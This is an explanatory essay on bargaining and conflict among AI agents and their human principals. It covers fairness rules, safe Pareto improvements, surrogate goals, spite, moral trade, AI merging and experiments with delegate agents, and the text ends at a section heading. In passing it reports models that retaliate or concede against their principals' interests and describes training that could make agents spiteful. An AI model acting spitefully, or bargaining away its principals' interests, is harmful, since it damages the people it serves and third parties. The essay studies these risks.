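The agents could avoid a race if each demanded only a fair share, as long as they agreed on what was fair. Suppose two players can choose a deal that gives them 8 and 4 or a deal that gives them 5 and 6, and both get nothing if they disagree. Three well-known rules for choosing a fair deal give these scores:

| Rule | Score of (8, 4) | Score of (5, 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
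| Utilitarian: add the payoffs | 12 | 11 | (8, 4) |
| Nash: multiply the payoffs | 32 | 30 | (8, 4) |
| Egalitarian: take the smaller payoff | 4 | 5 | (5, 6) |

None of the rules favours a player because of who they are, and each rests on a reasonable principle. If one player insists on the Nash rule and the other on the egalitarian rule, both get nothing.

A lottery between the two deals doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the rules also set different odds. The second deal's chance is 0% under the utilitarian rule, about 33% under the Nash rule, and 80% under the egalitarian rule. It is about 47% under a fourth rule, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could have hoped to get.

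The scale of the payoffs matters too. Doubling all the second player's payoffs leaves their preferences unchanged, but the utilitarian rule then picks the second deal (17 against 16) and the egalitarian rule picks the first (8 against 5). The Nash rule's choice stays the same. This may be a reason to prefer the Nash rule, though it won't persuade someone who thinks a fair deal has to compare how much each person gains. Two perfect reasoners could do all these calculations and still disagree about which deal is fair.

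In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained agents separately and then paired them up. In two social dilemmas, where only one outcome counted as cooperation, the agents generally cooperated with strangers. The researchers also used two bargaining games. In one, players repeatedly chose between a deal worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and a deal worth 2 to each. In the other, players collected coins on a grid. In both bargaining games, agents did slightly worse with strangers that followed the same fairness rule and much worse with strangers that followed a different one. In the coin game, some agents mistook the other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

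Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accepted several rules and switched when they detected a partner following a different one. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only if they had no rule in common. But if one agent accepts two rules and its partner accepts only one of them, the flexible agent will follow the partner's rule. Designers therefore face another game of Chicken, in which each has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that the others build flexible ones.

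These were small agents that knew each other's payoffs exactly. Language models learn from similar text and may share more ideas about fairness, but older ones were poor at compromise. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on Battle of the Sexes, the game in which students with high test scores were better at taking turns. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its own preferred option even when its partner alternated. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict its partner's move before choosing, so part of the problem was that it didn't use predictions it could make. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

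### Commitments with conditions

Each side could try to avoid conflict by committing to a demand only if it doesn't clash with the other's. In DiGiovanni's example, each AI could demand 60% unless it found that the other had locked in an incompatible demand. But a rival that knew about this condition could exploit it by locking in a high demand, so each AI might leave the condition out.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how commitment can go wrong even when programs can read each other's code. Two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Each person gets 3 from a meeting in their own favourite slot, 1 from a meeting in the other's favourite slot and nothing if they don't meet. A third slot is worth 1 to both.

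A flexible assistant asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to one coded to always insist. An insistent assistant gets 3 against a flexible one and nothing against another insistent one. Accepting the other person's favourite slot guarantees 1. If the other assistant is either flexible or insistent, insisting is better on average than accepting when the chance that it is flexible is above one in three. If both owners think the chance is that high, both send insistent assistants and the meeting never happens.

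Clifton suggests adding further layers of commitments. If two commitments clash, a second set specifies how to resolve the clash, and a third set applies if those clash as well. This helps if agents care less about winning in the later layers, but they could repeat the original dispute in each one.

Clifton also points to work by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness. Yudkowsky proposes that an agent refuse offers it considers unfair just often enough that the other agent gains nothing by making them. Suppose A demands 60 out of 100 and B thinks 50 is fair. If B accepts 82% of the time, they usually still make a deal, but A gets 49.2 on average, slightly less than the 50 it could have had by asking for an even split.

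B's policy is much less destructive than refusing every unfair offer, because B refuses less often when the disagreement about fairness is smaller. But the policy deters A only if A expects it. If A has already committed to demanding 60 because it expected B to give in, the policy limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

### Bargaining as before, but without the war

The remedies so far are meant to make the parties' demands compatible. A safe Pareto improvement leaves the demands unchanged but makes a clash between them less harmful. It changes how the parties bargain so that nobody is worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done.

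*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain. Each country can send an army or just its leader. An army always beats an unarmed rival, so by default both commissions send armies, and if both demand the desert, there is a war.

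The two parliaments could agree on different instructions. Each tells its commission to send only its leader, but to treat a clash between two leaders as though it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs, and should make the same decisions. This is what the countries themselves get:

| What the commissions choose | With armies | With leaders only |
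|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| One demands, the other refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments don't need to predict what the commissions will do or agree on who deserves the desert. Whatever the commissions choose, neither country does worse, and both do better if they would otherwise have gone to war.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the rival does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. The instructions must also be binding and conditional on each other, because a country that sent its army against an unarmed rival would get 5 and leave the rival with −5.

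*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that need only commitments the parties can check afterwards. Checking afterwards could be easier than proving in advance how a delegate values a clash. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider who can choose which game two people play and wants to be sure of helping them without predicting which equilibrium they will reach.

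Players without delegates can't simply pretend that a clash is terrible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, have them make real payments instead. In the version of Chicken above, the two drivers could agree to write "dare" or "yield" on paper instead of racing. If both write "dare", they both swerve in reality and get 3 each, but each then pays 13 to an outsider. That leaves each with −10, the same as in a crash, so they have the same reasons for caution as before.

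The drivers gain because the outsider buys this right from them in advance. In the equilibrium where they choose independently at random, each dares 2 times in 13, so both dare about 2.4% of the time. The right to collect 26 is then worth about 0.6, which the drivers can split. Like an insurer, they receive a small sum for certain and pay a large one if both dare.

The scheme needs an outsider who can't influence the game, and drivers who can afford to pay. It also assumes that payments can make up for any loss, which is hard to believe for a fatal crash or a nuclear war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their other methods on 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes and found that allowing payments between the players made safe Pareto improvements much more common. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could shift the gains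 between them.

### A decoy for threats

Similar reasoning applies to blackmail. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes giving an agent an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, in the hope that anyone making threats will target this surrogate goal instead of something the owner values.

Suppose a criminal can spend 10 to wreck a factory worth 100, and demands a ransom not to. The factory's AI agent pays nine times out of ten, and the criminal wrecks the factory when it refuses. The owner loses an average of 10 per threat to damage, plus the ransoms.

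Now suppose the owner changes the agent so that it hates seeing the criminal burn 9 of the criminal's own money as much as it hates losing the factory. The agent responds to both threats the same way, so the criminal earns as much by threatening to burn money as by threatening the factory, and saves 1 whenever the agent refuses. The owner still pays the same ransoms, but the factory survives. A surrogate goal therefore doesn't make an agent harder to exploit.

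The agent has to care about the decoy the right amount. If it cares too little, the criminal will go back to threatening the factory. If it cares too much, it will pay more often and attract more threats. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive the two threats are relative to each other. DiGiovanni suggests making the decoy slightly more attractive, to compensate the criminal for the risk that the agent won't respond to it the same way.

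### Would self-interested agents agree to this?

Capable agents may reject a safe Pareto improvement even though it would make everyone better off. An agent may worry that the other side will bargain harder because of it, or that they will each insist on a different one. It may also prefer a third option to both the original plan and the improved one.

DiGiovanni and colleagues address some of these worries with programs that renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the plans would clash, each proposes outcomes that are better for both, and they switch to one that both proposed. If no outcome appears in both proposals, they follow their original plans. Adding this step can't hurt an agent as long as others don't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

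DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, with a more elaborate version, agents with suitable beliefs have no reason to reject a guaranteed minimum. Each agent gets at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the version of Chicken above, this minimum is 1, which is what a driver gets by giving way completely. A driver can safely offer it because, when the two would otherwise crash, the other driver gets no more for daring than for yielding.

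However, the guarantee could change how the drivers choose. Suppose a crash really did become worth 1 to each driver. Daring would then earn 5 if the other driver yielded and 1 if not, while yielding would earn 3 or 1. Both would have reason to dare every time, and each would get 1. In the random equilibrium of the original game, each would have averaged about 2.7, including crashes. A safe Pareto improvement is safe only if the agents' plans stay the same, and agents that expect to be protected may plan more aggressively.

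DiGiovanni therefore considers two conditions that an agent might set before taking part. The first is that the other agent demands no more than it would have if the first agent had refused to take part. The second is that the other agent demands no more than it would have if it had known about the refusal before setting its demands. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected no safety net, meets the first condition but fails the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary. Both could be hard to verify because they concern what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

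Timing also matters. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how hard to bargain still has something to lose when it sets its demands. An agent that sets the demands for a successor with a surrogate goal may have nothing to lose, and so less reason to be careful. The pressure to commit early could also lead agents to rule out these arrangements before they have thought of them.

DiGiovanni thinks capable AIs are likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, to use safe Pareto improvements by default. In April 2026, DiGiovanni's informal impression was that the models then available were mostly poor at reasoning about them, even with a lot of background material. Stronger models have appeared since. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, its researchers have begun testing whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements.

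People could also rule them out by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that, as a precaution, forbids its AI ever to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

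## What if the parties' values are incompatible?

Contracts, treaties and safe Pareto improvements can help only if both parties prefer some other outcome to fighting. There usually is such an outcome, even when the parties want opposite things.

Suppose one agent wants to keep a forest wild, another wants to clear it for solar panels, and neither cares what the other wants. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, but a fight would ruin a fifth of the land for both purposes. Fighting would therefore give each agent 40% of the forest on average, while a border down the middle would give each 50%. Both expect to do better by dividing the forest than by fighting over it, so a deal is possible even though they share no values.

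### A coin toss instead of a fight

Dividing a resource can make it much less valuable. Suppose two agents dispute a resource and each values a share x at x², perhaps because each has a project that needs nearly all of it. Half the resource is then worth only a quarter as much as the whole. Each agent would win a fight with probability 0.5, and fighting lowers each agent's payoff by 0.1, so the expected value of fighting is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4.

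An agent will accept a share only if x² is at least 0.4, which means x must be at least 0.63. Two such shares add up to 1.26, so no division satisfies both agents. But they could toss a coin for the whole resource:

| Outcome | Average worth to each agent |
|---|---|
| Even split | 0.25 |
| Fight | 0.40 |
| Coin toss for everything | 0.50 |

These agents are risk-seeking, since they prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Fearon suggested that risk-seeking could leave two sides with no deal that both prefer to war, and that indivisible stakes could do the same. Powell disagrees, because war is itself a lottery, and a destructive one. Both sides would do better with a lottery that had the same odds and no fighting, whatever their attitude to risk.

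But as with other deals, the two agents have to roughly agree on their chances of winning a fight, and something has to hold the loser to the result.

### When the other side's losses count as gains

Powell's argument assumes that each side cares only about its own losses. A spiteful agent also gains something when the other side loses. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10. Each side's satisfaction is what it gets minus s times what the other side gets, where s measures its spite. Each side will settle for no less than (40 + 60s)/(1 + s).

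| Spite (s) on both sides | Least each side will accept | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 53.3 | No deal possible |

When s is above 1, each side enjoys the other's losses more than it minds its own, so both would prefer a more destructive war. If only A is spiteful, the range shrinks more slowly and disappears only when A cares only about hurting B. Their interests are then strictly opposed. B won't accept less than it expects from war, so any deal B would accept is no better for A than war.

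Clifton describes another kind of agent that can make a deal impossible. It would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents that prefer different settlements act as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

Clifton considers both extremes unlikely. Milder spite is still a concern because it allows smaller disagreements about who would win to rule out a deal. With s at 0.5 on both sides, a disagreement of 10 percentage points is enough, whereas without spite it would have to be more than 20 points.

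Training could make an AI system spiteful without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent has two options: 5 points each for itself and its rival, or 4 for itself and 1 for its rival. If training rewards points, the agent will learn to choose the first, but if training rewards finishing ahead, it will learn to give up a point so that its rival gets 4 fewer. Clifton compares this to the evolutionary pressures that may have produced spite in nature.

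The pressure to harm rivals depends on how many there are. In a contest between two agents, an agent that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 4 gains 3 points relative to that rival. In a contest among ten, the same trade lowers the average score of the other nine by only about 0.4 points, so the agent falls relative to that average.

An AI that learns its values from people could also pick up their worst behaviour in disputes, including behaviour they would reject on reflection. Clifton suggests removing training environments that reward hurting others and testing models for conflict-prone behaviour. Clifton bases the argument mainly on an analogy with evolution and doesn't estimate how likely AI systems are to become spiteful.

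### When money makes an offer worse

People sometimes refuse to trade something for any amount of material benefit. Psychologists call these commitments sacred values, though they needn't be religious. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues studied them among 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All the participants opposed the compromises the researchers described. The researchers classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees as "moral absolutists" because they ruled out a compromise no matter how much their people would gain from it.

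In one experiment, students each read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first was a two-state agreement under which Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In the second, Israel would also pay every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. The third offered no money, but Israel would formally give up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

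The money reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who weren't absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. The same happened in other experiments where the added benefit was a life free of violence. Symbolic concessions by the other side roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. The concessions seemed to work without making participants more confident that the deal would succeed.

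This shows that adding something valuable to an offer, the usual way to improve it, can make it less acceptable, though not that the absolutists would reject every deal. A negotiator who understood both sides well might do better with an apology. But the deals were hypothetical, and people who became less angry about a deal might still have rejected it. A lottery might offend absolutists as much as money did, since it would also treat a sacred place as something to be won or lost. If so, they couldn't use a lottery even if someone could enforce the result.

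What people regard as sacred or indivisible can change. Powell cites Ron Hassner, who argues that people become more likely to see disputed land as indivisible the longer a dispute lasts, and Stacie Goddard, who argues that whether they see it that way depends on how the two sides justify their claims while bargaining.

A more recent survey suggests that a deal can be acceptable to two populations overall even if many people in them hold sacred values. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in spring 2022 to rank possible peace deals. The deals covered eight issues, including settlements, water and access to holy sites. Each issue could either change in a specified way or stay as it was, which gives 256 possible deals. The researchers estimated that both populations, on average,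 preferred 55 of these to the existing situation.

Their method assumes that people will accept a loss on one issue for a gain on another, which absolutists say they won't do. An average can also hide a large minority that would fight the deal. Ginges and colleagues point out that a shift of a few percentage points can decide an election, as in 2006, when Hamas beat its main rival by 44% to 41%. The survey also predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza.

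### Trades between moral opponents

Moral disagreement can also make trade possible. Ord (2015) calls this "moral trade" in *Moral Trade* and gives the example of Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the change alone, but each thinks the exchange makes the world better.

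Even direct opponents can trade if they agree about something else. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights group and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control group. If the donations would cancel out, both would prefer that the full $2,000 go to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

Giving both donations to Oxfam instead can work even if each donor thinks their own campaign spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each would then count the two $1,000 campaign donations as a net gain of $500 for their own side. Oxfam would get $2,000, so they should agree if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as at their own campaign.

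However, a deal like this is also a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) models a Democrat and a Republican who each have $100 to give to their party or to public parks. Suppose each values a dollar for their own party at 1, a dollar for the other party at −1 and a dollar for parks at 0.5. If both give to their parties, each gets 0, and if both give to parks, each gets 100. But if one secretly gives to their party while the other gives to parks, the first gets 150 and the second gets −50.

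Inspecting receipts or having both sides leave a deposit with a third party could prevent this kind of cheating. But Ord points out that people also need to trust each other about what would have happened without the deal. Victoria can check whether Paul eats meat, but not whether he was about to give it up anyway, which even Paul might not know.

Pelc surveyed 2,244 Americans in 2024 and found that 86.2% would agree to give a political donation to a charity, such as a children's hospital, if a supporter of the other party did the same. The figure was 73% for a similar swap between supporters and opponents of abortion rights. No real money was at stake, so saying yes was easy. People with stronger views were less willing to swap, and so were people who had been told that legislators trade votes. Pelc also warns that political polarisation leaves fewer neutral causes. If parks and children's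 hospitals became partisan issues, opponents would have no neutral cause to give to instead.

Knowing what other people value can also help someone threaten them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice could offer to treat animals better in exchange for something she wants, but she could also threaten to mistreat them unless Bob pays her. Even if no one carries out such a threat, people who care about others could lose much of what they have to people who don't.

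### Merging two goals into one

AI agents might be able to avoid repeated bargaining by merging. *Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares them to two companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to negotiate and enforce contracts, while companies that merge have to keep managers acting in the owners' interests. AIs might avoid both problems by building a new AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and handing everything over to it. They would have to check its goals only once, during construction. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might eventually merge into a single agent this way.

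*values handshakes* describes two hypothetical AIs that could go to war. One wants paperclips and has a 60% chance of winning, and the other wants thumbtacks and has a 40% chance. They build a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix instead of dividing the universe.

A merged agent can use resources where they do the most for each goal. Suppose one region could produce 10 paperclips or 4 thumbtacks, and another could produce 4 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. If the agents divide each region in half, they can make 7 of each. A merged agent could make 10 of each. Trade could achieve the same result, but the agents would have to negotiate it.

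A weighted average can leave one party with nothing, though. Suppose a unit of material makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and the merged agent values paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4. It will make only paperclips. The thumbtack agent would do better by fighting, so it would refuse to merge. To get the 60–40 mix, the agents would have to write that division into the merged agent's goal, or use a lottery to decide which goal it gets.

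Merging doesn't help if the agents want exactly opposite things, because anything the merged agent does for one goal counts against the other. Today's AI systems also have no explicit list of what they value, so it is unclear how to average their goals. Dai suggests that other kinds of minds could agree to adopt a shared goal, with a trusted third party to check that everyone does. But if the minds keep joining into larger groups until only two groups are left, there may be no third party.

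### Would better reasoning bring values together?

Capable agents might not need to trade or merge if reasoning led them to want the same things. Forethought's essay considers several reasons to expect this. Some moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could settle many factual disputes and point out mistakes in people's reasoning. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women's rights have also moved in a similar direction in much of the world.

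The essay nevertheless concludes that people probably wouldn't converge. They agree about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants would both like to cure diseases. But if they had the power to redesign human life, they might want very different things. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place are still close together after walking ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

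Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If such truths exist, good reasoners might all discover them, but might not want to act on them. Otherwise, people who start with different values have less reason to arrive at the same ones. Even two people who came to believe that only happiness matters might disagree about which experiences are the happiest.

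Arguments may have little effect on sacred values in particular. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports brain scans of people in Barcelona who supported a radical Islamist group. Brain areas linked to weighing costs were less active when participants considered fighting for sacred values than for other values. One of these areas became active when participants who were open to peer influence saw that their peers' ratings differed from their own. This suggests, though only indirectly, that other people's opinions might sometimes influence people more than an argument about costs.

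Forethought also sets a much higher standard than peace requires. It asks whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, but avoiding a war may take only a willingness to divide what is in dispute.

Having the same values does not guarantee peace either. Ord gives the example of Mary and Susan, who both believe that people should put their own families first. They accept the same moral theory, but it gives them different goals. Two governments that each put their own security first might likewise fight over the same hill.

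Reflection could even leave people with less to trade. Suppose one group would be happy with a good life in the Milky Way, while another wants as many happy beings as possible. The first group could keep our galaxy and leave the rest to the second, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. But Forethought thinks reflection might lead more people to adopt goals they could always further with more resources. Two groups that each wanted every galaxy for a different purpose might have nothing to exchange, although they could still avoid war by dividing the galaxies.

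## Do capable AI delegates inherit their principals' conflicts?

People who want different things may soon leave much of their bargaining to AI agents. Such an agent is a delegate, and the person or organisation it serves is its principal.

Suppose Bill and Rose each send a delegate to decide whether to hand over a cap. If each delegate serves its principal perfectly, it values every outcome exactly as its principal does. The delegates therefore face the same Prisoner's Dilemma, and both keep the caps. More obedient or cleverer delegates would do no better, because neither delegate has served its principal badly.

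### Serving a principal and working together

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes control problems, where a delegate doesn't do what its principal wants, from cooperation problems, where delegates don't work well together even if each does what its principal wants.

In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beach road.

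| | Autobahn | Beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they tossed a coin for the right to use it alone, each would get 4 on average.

Sourbut and colleagues divide both problems into alignment, which concerns the delegates' goals, and capability, which concerns how well the delegates achieve them. This gives four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

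| Measure | What it captures | Example with the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely a delegate's preferences match its principal's | A car that cares only about speed scores low if its passenger wants a sea view |
| Individual capability | How much of the payoff within its reach a delegate gets, given what the others do | If the other car is on the beach road, a car that takes the autobahn three times in four gets 4.5 out of 6 and scores 0.75 |
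| Collective alignment | How closely the delegates' preferences match the average payoff of the group | The cars score below 1 because each wants the autobahn to itself |
| Collective capability | How far the delegates get from their worst equilibrium towards the best average they could reach | Two cars on the autobahn score 0, and two that toss a coin score 1 |

The measures are independent, so delegates can score 1 on both individual measures while the group does terribly. Suppose two delegates play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each 100, mutual defection gives each 1, defecting alone gives 101 and cooperating alone gives 0. Perfectly loyal and rational delegates both defect and get 1 each. Each gets 99 less than under mutual cooperation, a loss of 98% of the range between the lowest and highest payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily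 close to 100%.

Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how much the principals lose on average, compared with the best they could have had:

loss ≤ misalignment + r × [mistakes + (1 − CC) × (w\* − w₀)] + remainder

Here CC is collective capability, w\* is the best average payoff the delegates could reach, and w₀ is the average in their worst equilibrium. The factor r converts the delegates' payoffs into the principals', and the remainder covers cases where the delegates' payoffs give some principals more weight than others. If every delegate's payoffs are the same as its principal's, r is 1 and the remainder is zero. If the delegates also make no mistakes, only (1 − CC) × (w\* − w₀) is left. For the cars, this is (1 − CC) × (4 − 3), so the passengers can still lose 1 each even when their cars share their payoffs and make no mistakes.

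Similar preferences don't guarantee a good result either. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which the only equilibrium is nearly as bad as possible, even though the delegates want almost the same thing. The Traveler's Dilemma gives some idea of how this can happen. The two travellers' payoffs never differ by more than $4, yet perfect reasoners claim $2 when both could have claimed $100.

The researchers also generated random games with about ten outcomes, held three of the four measures at 0.9 and varied the other. The principals did better as any of the four rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games.

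None of this shows whether more capable delegates cooperate better. Sourbut and colleagues define collective capability by the results that delegates achieve, whether through commitments, communication, norms or institutions, so a high score could come from the delegates' own skill or from a good court system. They also point out that an observer who only sees delegates act alone can't tell how well they would do together. A company that tests its negotiating agent by itself could therefore fail to notice that the agent cooperates poorly with others.

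### Why an owner might choose a tougher delegate

The delegates discussed so far want what their principals want. But a principal can sometimes gain by appointing a delegate that wants something else. Economists call this strategic delegation. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies firms whose owners choose how to pay their managers.

In a simple version of their model, two firms make the same product. The price starts at 12 above the unit cost and falls by 1 for each unit the firms produce. If they collude, they produce 6 units in total and earn 6 per unit, so each firm makes 18. If the owners compete directly, each does best by producing (12 − x)/2 units when the other produces x, so both produce 4, earn 4 per unit and make 16.

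Now suppose an owner pays a manager for profit plus a bonus that makes each sale seem worth 2.4 more than it is. The manager will produce (14.4 − x)/2 units. If the rival's manager maximises profit as usual, the first firm produces 5.6 units and the second cuts back to 3.2. These are the profits of the two firms:

| | Rival pays for profit only | Rival also pays for sales |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for profit only | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
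| Also pays for sales | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Paying for sales is better for each owner whatever the other does. When both do it, each firm produces 4.8 units and makes 11.52, much less than if the owners had competed directly. The managers have done exactly what their owners paid them to do. Delegation has added a second Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the owners choose delegates. (Customers gain, because the price falls from 4 above cost to 2.4 above cost.)

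The result reverses when firms compete on price with products that aren't identical. A tough manager who undercuts a rival provokes it to cut its own price, while a gentle one gives the rival room to charge more. Fershtman and Judd find that owners then reward sales less than a contract based on profit alone would. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also finds that delegation brings price competition closer to collusion. Suppose a firm sells 12 − 2p + r units at price p when its rival charges r, and production costs nothing. Owners make 32 each if they compete directly, about 33.3 if both use gentler managers, and 36 if they collude. Delegation therefore makes competition fiercer when toughness makes the rival back off, and milder when it makes the rival fight back.

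A tough delegate changes the rival's behaviour only if the rival can see how tough it is and believes the owner won't secretly change its orders. Owners of AI agents might be able to show rivals the agent's code, which could make strategic delegation easier than it is with human managers. The insistent meeting assistants described earlier are an example of strategic delegation, since each owner hopes the other's assistant will give way. But owners could also set a delegate's goals to limit the damage from a clash, as with surrogate goals.

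### What delegates could do better

Delegates could also remove some conflicts. They can search through more possible trades than a person has time for. A delegate needn't let an insult stop it from accepting a good offer, although the language models that kept retaliating over old defections show that past offenses can also keep software from cooperating. And if software can enforce an agreement, a delegate could easily make many binding offers, each conditional on something the other side does.

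Most of the evidence so far is about finding trades. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and knew what the chips were worth to them, but not to the other players. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Players could use an AI advisor that suggested moves in one game, a coach that commented on their planned moves in another, and a delegate that could take their turn in the third. All three assistants used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could always ignore them.

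In an earlier study with the same game, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the possible gains. Access to a delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. The delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons. Still, 44% of players said they would choose the advisor for another game, and only 19% said they would choose the delegate.

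The difference seems to arise because players often changed or ignored an AI advisor's suggestions, while a delegate's proposals reached the other players unaltered. In the advisor games, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal created 3.20 points of joint gain on average, compared with 2.68 for the players' own proposals. People playing without AI tended towards cautious one-for-one chip swaps, which look fair but can miss large gains.

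Players chose when to use the AI, so its proposals may have come at more promising moments. The AI also took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left people with an advisor or coach less time to think. In simulations, all-AI groups achieved 59.5% of the possible gains. That maximum assumes that everyone's values are public, so some of the shortfall probably reflects private information that no bargaining skill could remove. Players could not threaten each other or break a deal, so the experiment shows that delegates can help people find trades, but not that they can get people out of a social dilemma.

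### Markets run by delegates

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested full delegation with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, each with a $100 budget, then advertised and haggled on Slack without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, some with agents of unequal strength. In the version whose deals counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

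The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees rated each deal's fairness on a seven-point scale, where either end meant that one side had got a raw deal. The ratings averaged about 4, the midpoint, and 46% of the employees said they would pay for such a service.

Some employees asked for a friendly negotiator and others for a ruthless one. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on selling prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. That suggests owners have little to gain by telling a delegate to be tough. The experiment isn't a good test of strategic delegation, though, because an instruction in an agent's own prompt isn't a commitment the other side can check.

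In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their taste, and their agents then traded the books with one another. The employees also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings matched theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times and found that changing the model affected the results more than changing the instructions.

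Other evidence suggests that principals affect the outcome more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially from one principal to another. It also points out that a firm can use agents to negotiate with suppliers it could never have dealt with individually, which multiplies both the gains and any systematic mistake. One such mistake may be giving in too easily. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews studies in which language models conceded on trades where people would have held out, and in which people exploited models by being persistent. Agents like these might reach agreement more often than their principals would, but partly by accepting worse terms for them.

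The markets also gave participants little reason to fight, since they were colleagues trading items like ping-pong balls and paperbacks. Even the agents' worst mistakes cost little money. For example, one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

### Conflicts that the principals wouldn't want

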